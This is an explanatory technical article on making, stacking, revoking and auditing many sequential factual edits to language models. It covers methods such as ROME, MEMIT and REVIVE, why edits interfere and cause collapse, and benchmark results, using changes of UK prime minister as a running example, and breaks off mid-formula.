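# Stacking, revoking and auditing many sequential edits to a language model

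## What a model edit is, and what it means to keep, revoke and audit one

A language model learns facts from text collected up to some date, and some of those facts later change. Retraining a model with billions of weights (the numbers that training adjusts) for every correction costs far too much, so researchers have developed ways to change a trained model's answers about one fact or case while leaving its other answers alone. Such a change is called a model edit, and the model before any edits is called the base model. A company that uses one model for years might apply thousands of edits, each to a model that earlier edits have already changed.

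The British prime minister is a convenient example because the office changes hands so often. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) uses it to introduce the problem. A model trained in 2019 might rank Theresa May above Boris Johnson as the likely prime minister, and an edit should reverse that order. Andy Burnham, who took office in July 2026, is the seventh prime minister in a decade, according to AsiaOne's *Burnham becomes UK's 7th prime minister in decade after Starmer resigns* (2026).

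A model whose training text ends in early 2024 answers that the UK prime minister is Rishi Sunak. After the July 2024 election, its operator edits the answer to Keir Starmer. On 22 June 2026 Starmer announces that he will leave within weeks, and Andy Burnham becomes the likely successor once Wes Streeting backs him (Carey, 2026, *Keir Starmer resigns*). Suppose an automated pipeline takes the wrong name from that day's news and edits the answer to Wes Streeting. On 1 July the operator makes an unrelated edit to correct a museum's opening hours. Burnham becomes prime minister on 20 July, and the next day somebody notices the mistake. The operator must remove the Streeting edit, but it is less obvious what state the model should be in afterwards.

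### Facts as triples, layers as stores

Editing research writes a fact as a triple (s, r, o) of subject, relation and object, such as (United Kingdom, prime minister, Keir Starmer). An edit replaces o with a new object o*. Triples have a direction, so "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" and the same statement reversed need two separate edits, as Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) point out in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. Plain triples also have no dates, which is a problem for facts that change over time, such as who holds an office. *History Matters* (2023) adds a start and an end to each triple. It requires a model edited to name a new American president to still answer correctly who was president in 2005.

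Many editing methods rest on a particular reading of one component of the transformer, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token, at each layer, by a vector, which is a list of numbers. Every layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on each token's vector separately. Without its constant terms, the feed-forward part computes

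FF(x) = f(x Kᵀ) V

The layer takes the dot product of the input vector x with each row of the matrix K, which gives one number per row. It then applies the function f, which typically sets negative numbers to zero. The output is the sum of the rows of the matrix V, weighted by the resulting numbers.

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed that each row of K detects a pattern in the text and that the matching row of V raises the probability of the words likely to come next. They drew 160 rows of K at random from a 16-layer model, collected the 25 passages that activated each row most strongly, and gave them to graduate students, who found at least one recurring pattern for every row. One row, for example, responded to television shows. The link from pattern to next word was clear only in the upper layers. A typical input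 activated between 10 and 50 percent of the 4,096 rows in a layer, so the layer does not simply store one fact per row.

Meng and colleagues changed this interpretation slightly, and many later editing methods adopted their version. They treat only the second matrix, W, as the store. The key k is the vector that enters W when the model processes the last token of the subject's name, and the value v is the vector that W should return for it, so that Wk = v. To make an edit, they average k over about fifty random openings followed by the subject, search for a v that makes the model output the new object, and change W so that it maps k to v while altering its output for other keys as little as possible. Because the key depends only on the subject, facts about the United Kingdom's prime minister, capital and currency all share one key, and the Streeting edit uses the same key as the earlier Starmer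 edit.

Their evidence for the location came from GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. They added noise to the subject's name, which lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points over 1,000 statements. Then they restored internal states one at a time. Restoring a single middle-layer state at the last token of the name raised the probability by 8.7 points, and most of that effect came through the feed-forward parts.

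### Where edits live, and how to measure them

A weight edit changes W. An external edit sits in a separate store or add-on module and leaves the base weights unchanged. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists memory modules, extra neurons, retrieved text added to the prompt, and low-rank adapters among the external kinds.

A low-rank adapter, or LoRA, adds a second path beside a frozen weight matrix W, so that the layer computes Wx + BAx. B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide, so they hold far fewer numbers than W. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while B and A at rank 8 (eight columns in B, eight rows in A) hold 65,536 in total. *Reversible Lifelong Model Editing via Semantic Routing-Based LoRA* (2026) gives every edit its own adapter and uses a routing table to activate it for matching inputs, so the operator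 withdraws an edit by deleting its entry in the table. An operator can also permanently add BA to W, which makes it a weight edit and leaves no separate adapter to delete.

For weight edits, then, one has to study the matrix itself. A norm measures the matrix's size. The usual choice is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For example, a matrix with 3 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere has norm 5. The norm of the difference between the edited matrix and the original measures how far the edits have moved the layer.

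Singular value decomposition splits a matrix into simple parts and ranks them:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, with σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …

Each part measures the input along one direction (v₁, v₂ and so on, unrelated to the values above), multiplies the result by a strength σ, and outputs it along another direction u. The matrix with 3 and 4 on its diagonal has two parts, with strengths 4 and 3. Keeping only the few strongest parts gives the closest approximation possible with that number of parts. A single edit by Meng and colleagues' method adds exactly one such part to W, and an adapter of rank 8 adds at most eight, though the added parts then mix with those already there from training.

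Researchers also distinguish between single, batch and sequential editing. In single editing, they change one fact in a fresh copy of the base model, measure the result and start again from the base. Batch editing computes one weight change for all edits together, starting from the base model. Sequential editing applies each edit to the model left by the previous edit. The prime minister's case has to be sequential, because nobody could have included Burnham in a batch in 2024. A single batch also can't hold both Starmer and Burnham as current prime minister, because one key would need two values, so the operator must first remove the outdated one. With an open Llama model of 8 billion weights, Liu and colleagues found that batch editing was still effective at 10,000 edits, while two well-known methods applied sequentially failed after 2,000.

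### Success, generality, locality

Three measurements recur in almost every experiment. The success rate, also called "reliability" or "efficacy", is the share of edits that work on the prompt they were made for, such as "Who is the prime minister of the UK?" Generality is the share that also work on paraphrases, such as "Who is the UK PM?" Locality, also called "specificity", is the degree to which answers to unrelated questions stay the same. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of asking which team Messi plays for.

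Most of the numbers come from two test sets. CounterFact, by Meng and colleagues, contains 21,919 records, each of which specifies a false fact to which the base model assigns low probability. *On Reversibility as Language Model Behavioral Property in Parametric Knowledge Editing* (Caddeo, Sanguinetti and Atzori, 2026) reproduces one record, which changes the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. The record comes with two paraphrases and ten neighbourhood prompts about other French speakers, such as Léon Blum, whose mother tongue should remain French. False targets are useful for testing because an edited model that answers "English" cannot have got that answer from its training.

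ZsRE comes from *Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension* (2017), in which Levy, Seo and colleagues attached natural questions to relations to train systems that extract facts from text. Editing researchers reused the questions, and each record now has a question with its target answer, a rephrased question, and an unrelated question to test locality. The rephrasings come from translating the question into another language and back, according to *Energy-Regularized Sequential Model Editing on Hyperspheres* (2025). *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) observes that ZsRE contains true facts, which a model learns more easily, and that facts edited in this question form do not carry over to the model's generated text.

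No single score is enough to judge an edit. When Meng and colleagues fine-tuned one layer of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, on single CounterFact edits, success was 100 percent and generality 96.6, but locality fell from 83.0 to 10.3 because the model had started to give the new answer for neighbouring subjects too. Their own method, ROME, scored 99.9 on success, 99.1 on generality and 78.9 on locality.

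The scores also mean different things in different datasets. A CounterFact edit counts as a success if the new object is more probable than the old one, even if the model would output neither. On ZsRE, the new answer must be the model's most probable one, but the locality test is weak because damage tends to fall on related subjects and the test's questions rarely involve one. Unedited GPT-2 XL answered 24.2 percent of these unrelated questions correctly, and every editing method in Meng and colleagues' comparison scored between 23.2 and 24.9 percent. The specificity score in *EngramEdit* (2026) counts answers that became correct after editing as well as those that stayed correct, so a high score need not mean that the model preserved its original answers.

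Each record in either set specifies one change to one fact. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Unveiling the Pitfalls of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, tested what happens when the same fact changes twice, as it does for the prime minister. They used MEMIT, a successor of ROME that spreads each edit over several layers. On GPT-2 XL, the newest answer was more probable than the intermediate one in 84 percent of cases, but the intermediate answer lost only about a third of its probability. The second edit worked far better on GPT-J, where the newest answer was more probable in 99.6 percent of cases and the intermediate one lost 89 percent of its probability.

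### Three demands on a history of edits

An operator with thousands of edits needs them to be persistent, revocable and auditable. An edit persists if its success, generality and locality still hold after all the later edits. It is revocable if the operator can withdraw it, by any method, and keep the others. The edit history is auditable if somebody who did not make the edits can find out which ones the model received, in what order and why, and can check that the model in service matches that account. This requires an edit log, which records every edit with its order, its reason and the data needed to repeat or remove it.

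An edit can meet one of these demands without meeting the others. A weight edit may last for years but be impossible to withdraw cleanly because nobody kept its data. An external edit can be deleted in a moment, but without a log entry nobody can later establish that it existed. In the prime minister's case, an auditor would want to know that users received a wrong name from 22 June to 21 July, and why. Once the edit has been completely removed, the model holds no evidence of this, so the log must be kept outside the model.

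### Four meanings of "undo"

On 21 July the operator can "undo" the Streeting edit in four ways:

| Operation | Prime minister | Museum hours | State of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback to the version saved just before the Streeting edit | Starmer | old, wrong hours | identical to the saved version |
| Exact removal | Starmer | correct | as if the operator had made only the Starmer and museum edits |
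| Behavioural reversal by a counter-edit | Starmer | correct, unless the counter-edit disturbs them | Starmer, Streeting and museum edits, plus the counter-edit |
| New edit with today's answer | Burnham | correct, unless the new edit disturbs them | Starmer, Streeting and museum edits, plus the Burnham edit |

These are four different models, and only the last gives the name of the actual prime minister. Revoking the Streeting edit restores an answer that was correct when the operator wrote it but is now out of date. If somebody had noticed the mistake on 23 June, when Starmer was still in office, the counter-edit and the new edit would have been the same request. By late July, an operator who wants both a clean history and a correct answer has to remove the Streeting edit exactly and then write the Burnham edit.

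It is simplest to use "rollback" only for restoring a saved version, which also drops every later change. The literature uses the word more loosely. Caddeo and colleagues apply it to a counter-edit, and *OneEdit* (Zhang, Xi and colleagues, 2024) applies it to subtracting the stored weight change of one edit, which the paper describes as eliminating the edit perfectly.

Subtracting an edit's weight change often does not remove the edit exactly. Exact removal gives the weights that would result from recomputing the batch without the unwanted edit or, with sequential editing, from replaying all the other edits in order from the base model. A sequential editor computes each change from the current weights. The museum edit started from weights that already contained the Streeting edit, and might have come out slightly differently without it. Subtracting the Streeting change leaves any such difference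 in place.

Behavioural reversal is a weaker standard that requires only that the old answers return. Caddeo and colleagues tested it on CounterFact with GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, restarting from the base model after each cycle of edit and counter-edit. Across three methods, the original object again became more probable than its replacement in 98.9 to 100 percent of cases. But the counter-edits did not restore the original models. After fine-tuning GPT-J one way and then back, locality was 99.3 percent, well above the 83.0 percent that Meng and colleagues measured in the unedited model. The higher score probably reflects damage rather than recovery. The neighbours in CounterFact share the original object, so a model pushed towards answering "French" for everybody would get nearly all of them right. The same models also predicted ordinary text worse than the base model did, and worse than they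 had before the counter-edit.

Li and colleagues found that reversing an edit can leave damage that a check of the edited answer alone would miss. They chose relations with several right answers, such as the awards a person has received, then used one edit to replace a right answer and a second to restore it. On GPT-J, ROME and MEMIT restored that answer in more than 99 percent of cases, but between 57 and 79 percent of the other correct answers ended up less probable than in the base model.

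## Why edits disturb one another, and how the damage builds up

The other awards in that test belonged to the same person as the edited award, so they all depended on the same key. Overlap between keys is the simplest reason one weight edit disturbs another. The disturbance follows from the arithmetic of changing a matrix, whatever the matrix stores.

### The smallest edit and its side effects

Take a layer that multiplies each key by a matrix W. For the key k it currently returns Wk, and after the edit it should return v. The gap between the two is r = v − Wk. Of all the changes to W that close this gap, the one with the smallest Frobenius norm gives

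W′ = W + r kᵀ / (kᵀk)

The number kᵀk is the dot product of the key with itself, which is its squared length. Multiplying W′ by k gives Wk + r, which equals v, so the edit works. This is a rank-one update because every row of the added matrix is a multiple of k.

For any other key q, the edited layer returns

W′q = Wq + r (kᵀq) / (kᵀk)

The edit changes the output for q by r times the ratio kᵀq / kᵀk, which measures how far q points along k. If q and k are at right angles, the ratio is 0 and the output for q stays the same. If they are identical, the ratio is 1 and the output for q changes by the full r.

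Suppose W has one row and two columns and starts at (0, 0). The first edit should make the layer return 1 for the key k₁ = (1, 0). The gap is 1 and the squared length of k₁ is 1, so W becomes (1, 0). The second edit should make the layer return −1 for k₂ = (0.6, 0.8). It currently returns 0.6, so the gap is −1.6. The squared length of k₂ is also 1, so the update adds −1.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−0.96, −1.28), and W becomes (0.04, −1.28). The layer now returns −1 for k₂, as intended, but its output for k₁ has fallen from 1 to 0.04. An overlap of 0.6 between the keys was enough to undo nearly all of the first edit because the second edit had to close a large gap in the opposite direction.

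The layer could have stored both answers, since W = (1, −2) returns exactly 1 for k₁ and −1 for k₂. Batch editing would find this matrix by solving for both at once. Sequential editing misses it because the second update is computed without the first key. Reversing the order shifts the error to k₂, which then returns −0.04, while k₁ returns 1. Repeating the two edits in turn would approach the right matrix, since each round cuts the remaining error to 36 percent of its previous size, but an operator with thousands of edits would have to keep reapplying all of them.

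ROME, the method of Meng and colleagues, uses a refined form of the same update:

W′ = W + r (C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The matrix C summarises which keys occur in a sample of Wikipedia text. The simple formula is the special case where C is the identity matrix. Including C⁻¹ weakens the update along directions that are common in ordinary text. This protects the model's existing knowledge but not earlier edits, because Meng and colleagues compute C once, before the first edit.

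### How much real keys overlap

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, extended this formula to a long series of edits. Write p(kᵢ, kⱼ) for the overlap between the keys of edit i and edit j, now computed with C:

p(kᵢ, kⱼ) = kᵢᵀC⁻¹kⱼ / kᵢᵀC⁻¹kᵢ

After n edits, the layer's output for edit j has moved away from its intended value by

p(kⱼ₊₁, kⱼ) rⱼ₊₁ + p(kⱼ₊₂, kⱼ) rⱼ₊₂ + … + p(kₙ, kⱼ) rₙ

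Each later edit adds one term to the disturbance of an earlier edit. After 1,000 edits, the first has 999 terms and the last has none, so the oldest edits should be damaged most. Comparing the oldest edits with the newest would test this. A fact from the model's original training has one term from every edit.

The sum is exact for ROME, which changes a single layer and so leaves the keys entering that layer unchanged. But MEMIT changes several layers, and a change in a lower layer also shifts the keys that reach the higher ones. The model can still answer correctly when its output shifts, because the right word can remain the most probable one until the shift becomes large.

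Hu and colleagues measured how much keys overlap in practice by computing p for all pairs among 128 subjects from CounterFact, in every layer of eleven models with up to 13 billion weights. Most values were close to zero, but every layer had some overlap, and a few pairs overlapped strongly. The researchers attribute this to superposition, in which a layer has to represent more things than it has dimensions, so it places them at nearly right angles because they cannot all be at right angles. Within a family of models, the values clustered more tightly around zero as the models grew, so a given edit should disturb fewer others in a larger model.

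Some of the strongest overlaps are unexpected. In the first layer of GPT-J, p was 1.00 for the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky, and also for Windows 8.1 and Mac OS X 10.1. An edit in that layer that made French Mayakovsky's native language would do the same to Bukovsky. Spelling may explain these overlaps better than the close relation in meaning that Hu and colleagues suggest. GPT-J runs its attention and feed-forward parts side by side, so the first feed-forward part receives only the last token of a name, and two names that end in the same token would have identical keys there. ROME normally edits GPT-J at a later layer, where the keys can differ.

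The argument that superposition causes edits to fail rests on a derivation and measured overlaps. Changing the overlap and checking whether edits then last longer would give stronger evidence.

Edits about the same subject come closer to such a test. In ROME and MEMIT, they share one key, which then has to return two values. A single vector could in principle carry both facts, but the search for the second value has no term to protect the first edit. It rewards only the second answer, with a safeguard that keeps the model's continuation of a prompt like "United Kingdom is a" stable.

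CounterFact has only 1.1 records per subject on average, so a long series of edits drawn from it hardly tests what happens when edits share a subject. In *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters*, Duan, Duan and colleagues (2025) therefore built a dataset of 4,503 subjects with an average of 4.9 facts each. They compared series whose first and last edits shared a subject with series whose first and last edits did not, repeating each comparison 30 times with different facts. Under ROME, MEMIT and a related method called PMET, the first edit scored much lower when the last one shared its subject. Fine-tuning and two other methods were hardly sensitive to shared subjects, though they also edited less well in general.

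In a simpler test with two MEMIT edits to GPT-J, the keys of same-subject edits pointed in almost exactly the same direction, and the first edit succeeded far less often than when the subjects differed. Computing both edits in one batch did not solve the problem, which is expected if one key has to return two values. Duan and colleagues chose which edits shared a subject, so the experiment shows that sharing a subject causes damage. The key's role in that damage is still an inference, because facts about one subject are also related in meaning. Edits in one language can also degrade earlier edits in another, as Sun, Qu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Mitigating Negative Interference in Multilingual Sequential Knowledge Editing through Null-Space Constraints*.

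### Editing the same fact again

Sometimes a later edit should completely erase an earlier one, as when Burnham replaces Streeting as the model's answer. Li and colleagues changed the same fact twice with MEMIT as a reference point for harder cases. The harder cases come from ConflictEdit, a dataset of thousands of pairs of edits that they built from Wikidata, a public database of facts.

In a "reverse" pair, the two edits change the same relationship, stated in opposite directions. The first edit makes Jacques the husband of Marie, and the second makes Maurice the wife of Jacques, so "Marie's husband is Jacques" should no longer hold. In a "composite" pair, the edits are linked by a third fact, such as Shakespeare having written *Hamlet*. The first edit changes the language of *Hamlet* from English to French, and the second changes Shakespeare's language from French to German, so the model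 should now answer that the play was written in German.

For each pair, Li and colleagues measured how much of the older answer's probability was lost through the second edit. A loss of 100 percent means the probability fell to zero, and a negative number means it rose. The last column gives the loss for the third fact in composite pairs, which should have stayed at zero. MEND, by Mitchell and colleagues, trains a second network to turn the gradient for one correction into a weight change.

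| Model and method | Older answer, same question | Older answer, reverse pair | Older answer, composite pair | Third fact, composite pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, fine-tuning | 70.9 | 71.1 | 64.3 | 88.8 |
| GPT-2 XL, MEND | 60.0 | 60.5 | 43.5 | 72.1 |
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 96.9 | −0.7 | 37.0 | 69.6 |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 32.3 | −1.6 | −1.5 | 24.6 |
| GPT-J, fine-tuning | 99.9 | 97.2 | 89.0 | 90.0 |
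| GPT-J, MEND | 82.4 | 60.7 | 64.0 | 43.0 |
| GPT-J, ROME | 94.3 | 0.1 | 39.3 | 81.0 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 88.9 | −1.2 | 28.8 | 64.5 |

ROME does well when both edits concern the same question because their keys are the same. In the rank-one formula, the overlap is then 1, and the second update replaces the first output entirely. Some of the old answer can still remain because ROME edits an average key, while each prompt produces a slightly different one. MEMIT did poorly on GPT-2 XL partly because even a single MEMIT edit succeeded in only 79.2 percent of cases on that model.

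With reverse pairs, ROME and MEMIT left the older answer almost untouched. The first edit changed the output for Marie's key and the second changed the output for Jacques's key, so nothing overwrote "Marie's husband is Jacques". Low overlap is desirable between unrelated edits, but here it preserved an answer that should have been removed. Fine-tuning and MEND compute their changes from the whole sentence, which names both people, and they removed much more of the older answer.

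The composite pairs failed in two ways. The older answer often kept much of its probability, while the fact linking Shakespeare to *Hamlet* lost up to 90 percent of its own. In the researchers' example, this fact and the second edit both have Shakespeare as their subject, so they share a key, which could explain why ROME damaged the fact. But fine-tuning did even more harm without using such a key, so key overlap can't be the only way edits damage related facts.

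### Gradual decline and sudden collapse

Two edits about unrelated subjects usually disturb each other only slightly, but a model in continuous use may receive thousands. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) tested long series of edits on GPT-J and GPT-2 XL, using four sets of 1,000 CounterFact records in which no subject appeared twice. With ROME, nearly every new edit worked at first, but locality fell steadily and a slowly growing share of earlier edits stopped working. Then, between the 100th and the 1,000th edit, a single edit broke the model. Most earlier edits disappeared, new ones began to fail, and the model could no longer do ordinary tasks such as judging whether a film review was positive.

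The edits that broke the model, which the paper calls "disabling edits", did not depend on the edits before them. The same edit also broke a fresh copy of the model, and it moved the layer's weights about 400 times as far as a normal edit did. On GPT-J, MEMIT lasted for about 1,400 edits and lost roughly a third as many earlier edits as ROME. MEMIT's collapse, by contrast, built up over the series, since the fact that finally broke the model caused no collapse when it was edited first.

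Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *WilKE*, found that over 1,024 ROME edits, the norm of the edited layer grew both slowly and in sudden jumps at particular facts, until it was hundreds of times its original size. The jumps occurred at the same facts whatever the order of the edits. The researchers attributed them to ROME editing one fixed layer, since the same facts caused no such jump at certain other layers. Their method, which picks a layer for each fact, scored 46.2 percent higher overall than existing methods on GPT-2 XL and 67.8 percent higher on GPT-J.

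A programming fault turned out to be the better explanation for the jumps. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, compared ROME's published code with its formula. The formula uses one key throughout, averaged over prompts with random openings. The code used that average in some places and the key from the plain prompt in others, so that it computed

change = (v − W k_plain) (C⁻¹k_avg)ᵀ / (k_avgᵀC⁻¹k_plain)

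Mixing the two keys makes little difference when they are similar, but when they differ greatly, the denominator can come close to zero, and dividing by it makes the change enormous.

*Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) explains why this happened only with certain facts. On GPT-2 XL, the denominator averaged 0.04 for edits that broke the model and 9.60 for normal ones, so the same numerator produced a change about 240 times as large in the harmful edits. In nearly all the harmful cases on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, the subject was a single token at the very start of the prompt. The first token has no earlier tokens to draw on, and its internal vectors are quite different from those of later tokens. Adding a random opening moves the subject out of the first position, so the averaged key no longer resembles the plain key. Newer models such as Llama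 3 put a special marker at the start of every input, so the subject is never first. These models also collapsed when Yang and colleagues removed the marker.

Using the averaged key throughout prevented the collapse. In the worst case, a single edit to GPT-2 XL had raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, to 26,085. With the corrected code, the worst case was 70.7, close to the unedited model's 68.8. But for the facts whose edits had caused the collapse, the edit now applied to a key that the plain prompt did not produce. Only 5.2 percent of these edits worked on GPT-2 XL when tested with the plain prompt, though all of them worked when the researchers put a random opening in front of it.

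This evidence comes from an intervention, since Yang and colleagues changed one element of the code and the collapse disappeared. The result is also evidence that the fixed layer is not the root cause, because the corrected code still edits that layer. The layer may still contribute, because the first token's vectors become less similar to other tokens' vectors as they pass through GPT-2 XL and GPT-J.

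Correcting the fault didn't stop the slow decline. Gupta and colleagues made 5,000 sequential edits to GPT-J and then tested all of them. Success was 97.9 percent with the corrected code and 62.4 percent with the original. But even with the corrected code, locality fell to 59.5 percent, compared with 80.6 percent when they made each edit on a fresh model. Similarly, Hu and colleagues had found that the norm kept rising steadily after they removed the facts that caused jumps.

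*Model Editing at Scale* attributes the slow decline to a growing mismatch between layers. Training adjusts all the layers together, but editing changes only one, until the later layers can no longer use its output. The evidence is that the edited layer moved further from its original weights as performance fell. Both changes might simply result from the growing number of edits, since each edit moves the layer further and also adds interference.

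### Whether the disturbances cancel out

How fast the damage grows depends on how much the overlaps cancel when they are summed. The overlaps that Hu and colleagues measured average about zero, so different edits push a given output in opposite directions. If the pushes were independent, 10,000 of them of size 0.01 would typically add up to about 1 (0.01 × √10,000), compared with 100 if they all pointed the same way.

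In *Modality-Decoupled Online Recursive Editing*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found signs that successive edits tend to change a model's weights in similar directions. They used MEND to make ten successive edits to BLIP2-OPT, a model that takes images as well as text, and compared which weights each edit changed most. The early edits changed different weights, but later ones repeatedly changed a small shared set, which the researchers call an "edit core", mostly in similar directions. The similarity between two edits declined only slowly as the number of edits between them grew. Earlier edits stopped working over the same series.

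The evidence comes from only ten edits to one model by one method, and it shows only a correlation between the shared weights and the lost edits. MEND is also unusually fragile. In the 2024 experiments with GPT-J, it lost nearly all earlier edits almost at once, so the pattern may be stronger with MEND than with ROME or MEMIT. The researchers then designed an editor that discourages changes along heavily used directions, and it retained edits better than the alternatives. But this editor also keeps separate statistics for images and text, so the improvement can't be attributed to spreading edits out alone.

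### Damage to the strongest directions

A model that collapses loses general abilities as well as facts, and the rank-one formula may explain how. The formula applies to every input, including v₁, the direction to which the layer responds most strongly. If an edit's key lies partly along v₁, the edit changes the output for any text that uses this direction, whatever the text is about.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, tested how much general ability depends on such directions in the feed-forward matrices of Llama 3, a model with 8 billion weights. They split the matrices by singular value decomposition and rebuilt them from only the strongest parts, which held 5 percent of the "energy" (the sum of the strengths σ). The rebuilt model kept about 62.6 percent of the original's score on four language tasks.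 This figure overstates how much ability survived, because several of the tasks have only two possible answers and guessing would earn part of the score.

Next they divided the directions into ten groups of equal energy and added the same total amount of random noise to one group at a time. Noise in the strongest groups sharply reduced performance, while noise in the weakest three had little or no effect. The strongest groups contain fewer directions, so each direction in them received more noise, which may explain part of the difference. Both interventions support the claim that damage to the strong directions is especially harmful, although neither involves an edit.

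Zhang and colleagues tested how edits affect these directions by applying 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 with MEMIT, in 20 rounds of 100. Editing success and general ability were stable at first, deteriorated quickly after round 10 and had almost vanished by round 20. Individual strong directions gradually rotated until they were nearly at right angles to their original positions. This part of the evidence is correlational, and the timing doesn't fit perfectly, because the strongest part of the matrix as a whole became sharply less similar to the original only after about round 15, when performance had already been falling for several rounds.

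The researchers' remedy, REVIVE, filters each weight change before it reaches the model. It rewrites the change as a sum of terms uᵢvⱼᵀ, each connecting one input direction of the current matrix with one output direction. It then deletes every term that involves a protected direction and applies the rest. The experiments protected the strongest directions that together hold 10 percent of the energy. For the small matrix with 3 and 4 on its diagonal, protecting the stronger part would leave only the top-left entry open to change. The filter works with many editing methods because it needs only the finished weight change. It added about 2 percent to MEMIT's running time on Llama 3.

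The results for MEMIT on CounterFact, in percent, were as follows:

| Llama 3 | Success | Generality | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 7.0 | 9.4 | 89.7 |
| 10,000 edits, no filter | 62.3 | 55.0 | 48.1 |
| 10,000 edits with REVIVE | 95.6 | 84.6 | 62.2 |
| 20,000 edits with REVIVE | 91.9 | 79.7 | 56.9 |

Without the filter, MEMIT reduced general ability almost to zero after 3,000 edits. AlphaEdit, a method designed for sequential editing, lasted until about 8,000. When Zhang and colleagues combined editing methods with REVIVE, the edited models kept 86.3 percent of their general performance on average after 10,000 edits. REVIVE also raised the success rate of MEND, which does not compute its changes from a subject's key, from zero to 81.2 percent after 1,000 single edits to GPT-J on ZsRE.

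REVIVE provides the strongest evidence that damage to the dominant directions causes collapse, because blocking changes to those directions prevented it. But REVIVE also makes the changes much smaller. Over 10,000 MEMIT edits, the norm of one GPT-J layer rose from 105.5 to 20,946.7 without REVIVE, but only to 163.5 with it. Smaller changes are unlikely to be the whole explanation, since editing with PRUNE, which also limits the size of changes, still led to collapse in the same comparison. Filtering out the same number of randomly chosen directions would have been a more direct test.

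REVIVE does much less for locality. After 20,000 edits, Llama 3 scored 56.9 percent on CounterFact's neighbouring subjects, where a model that chose at random between the old and new objects would score 50. Protecting more directions improves locality but weakens the edits. When the researchers raised the protected share of the energy from 5 to 30 percent, locality after 10,000 edits rose from 59.7 to 71.9 percent and generality fell from 86.0 to 67.6. MEMIT applied the 20,000 edits in batches of 100, so it changed the weights only 200 times, compared with 5,000 separate changes in Gupta and colleagues' test of ROME.

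## Weight updates that take earlier edits into account

REVIVE protects the strongest directions of a matrix, regardless of which edits came before. An editor can also protect the earlier edits directly, since it has already computed their keys. In the example with two overlapping keys, the second update could then have produced W = (1, −2), which satisfies both edits.

### Editing as least squares with a penalty

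Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, derived MEMIT from a compromise between new facts and old ones. They place the keys of the new facts side by side in a matrix K₁, their values in V₁, and the keys of the model's existing knowledge in K₀. MEMIT then finds the change Δ that minimises

‖(W + Δ)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖ΔK₀‖²

where the bars stand for the Frobenius norm. The first term is the squared error on the new facts. The second is a penalty for changing the layer's output for old keys. This is a regularised least-squares problem ("regularised" refers to the penalty), and it has an exact solution:

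Δ = R K₁ᵀ (K₁K₁ᵀ + K₀K₀ᵀ)⁻¹, with R = V₁ − WK₁

R holds the gaps between the intended outputs and the current ones. The solution needs only K₀K₀ᵀ from the keys that the model learned in training, and Meng and colleagues estimate it as λC because nobody can list all of those keys. C summarizes ordinary keys as it does in ROME, and λ, typically 15,000, sets the weight of the penalty relative to the new facts. The matrix in brackets must also have an inverse. According to *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation* (2025), this requires a sample of at least 6,399 independent keys when each key has 6,400 numbers and each update contains a single edit.

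MEMIT moves the output only part of the way to its target, whereas ROME moves it all the way. For a single edit with key k, MEMIT covers a fraction E / (1 + E) of the distance, where E = kᵀC⁻¹k / λ. If E is 9, the output moves 90 percent of the way. *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls E the "editability" of an edit. It is high for keys that point in directions that are rare in ordinary text. The paper's editor relaxes the penalty for hard edits and tightens it for easy ones.

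### Three treatments of earlier edits

In their work on batch and sequential editing, Liu and colleagues sort sequential editors by how they treat the keys of earlier edits. In the table, Wⱼ is the matrix after edit j, W₀ is the base model's matrix, and rⱼ is the gap edit j has to close.

| Group | Update | Matrix to invert |
|---|---|---|
| History-agnostic | Wⱼ = Wⱼ₋₁ + rⱼkⱼᵀS⁻¹ | S = λC + kⱼkⱼᵀ |
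| History-regularised | Wⱼ = Wⱼ₋₁ + rⱼkⱼᵀAⱼ⁻¹ | Aⱼ = λC + k₁k₁ᵀ + … + kⱼkⱼᵀ |
| Batch-equivalent | Wⱼ = Wⱼ₋₁ + (rⱼ − (Wⱼ₋₁ − W₀)kⱼ) kⱼᵀAⱼ⁻¹ | the same Aⱼ |

MEMIT as first published is history-agnostic, because its formula has no term for earlier edits. However, the sequential form of MEMIT given in *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) includes a term for earlier keys, which makes that form history-regularised.

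History-regularised editors extend the penalty to changes that disturb earlier edits. The matrix Aⱼ grows along every direction an earlier edit used, so its inverse shrinks later changes along those directions. AlphaEdit, the best-known editor in this group, also replaces the penalty for old knowledge with a stricter constraint, a null-space projection.

The projection works as follows. Fang and colleagues take the keys of 100,000 Wikipedia facts and find the directions that these keys hardly use. A matrix P keeps the part of a vector that lies along the unused directions and discards the rest. Any change of the form ΔP then leaves the output for the sampled keys as it was. The full update is

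ΔP = R K₁ᵀP (KₚKₚᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹

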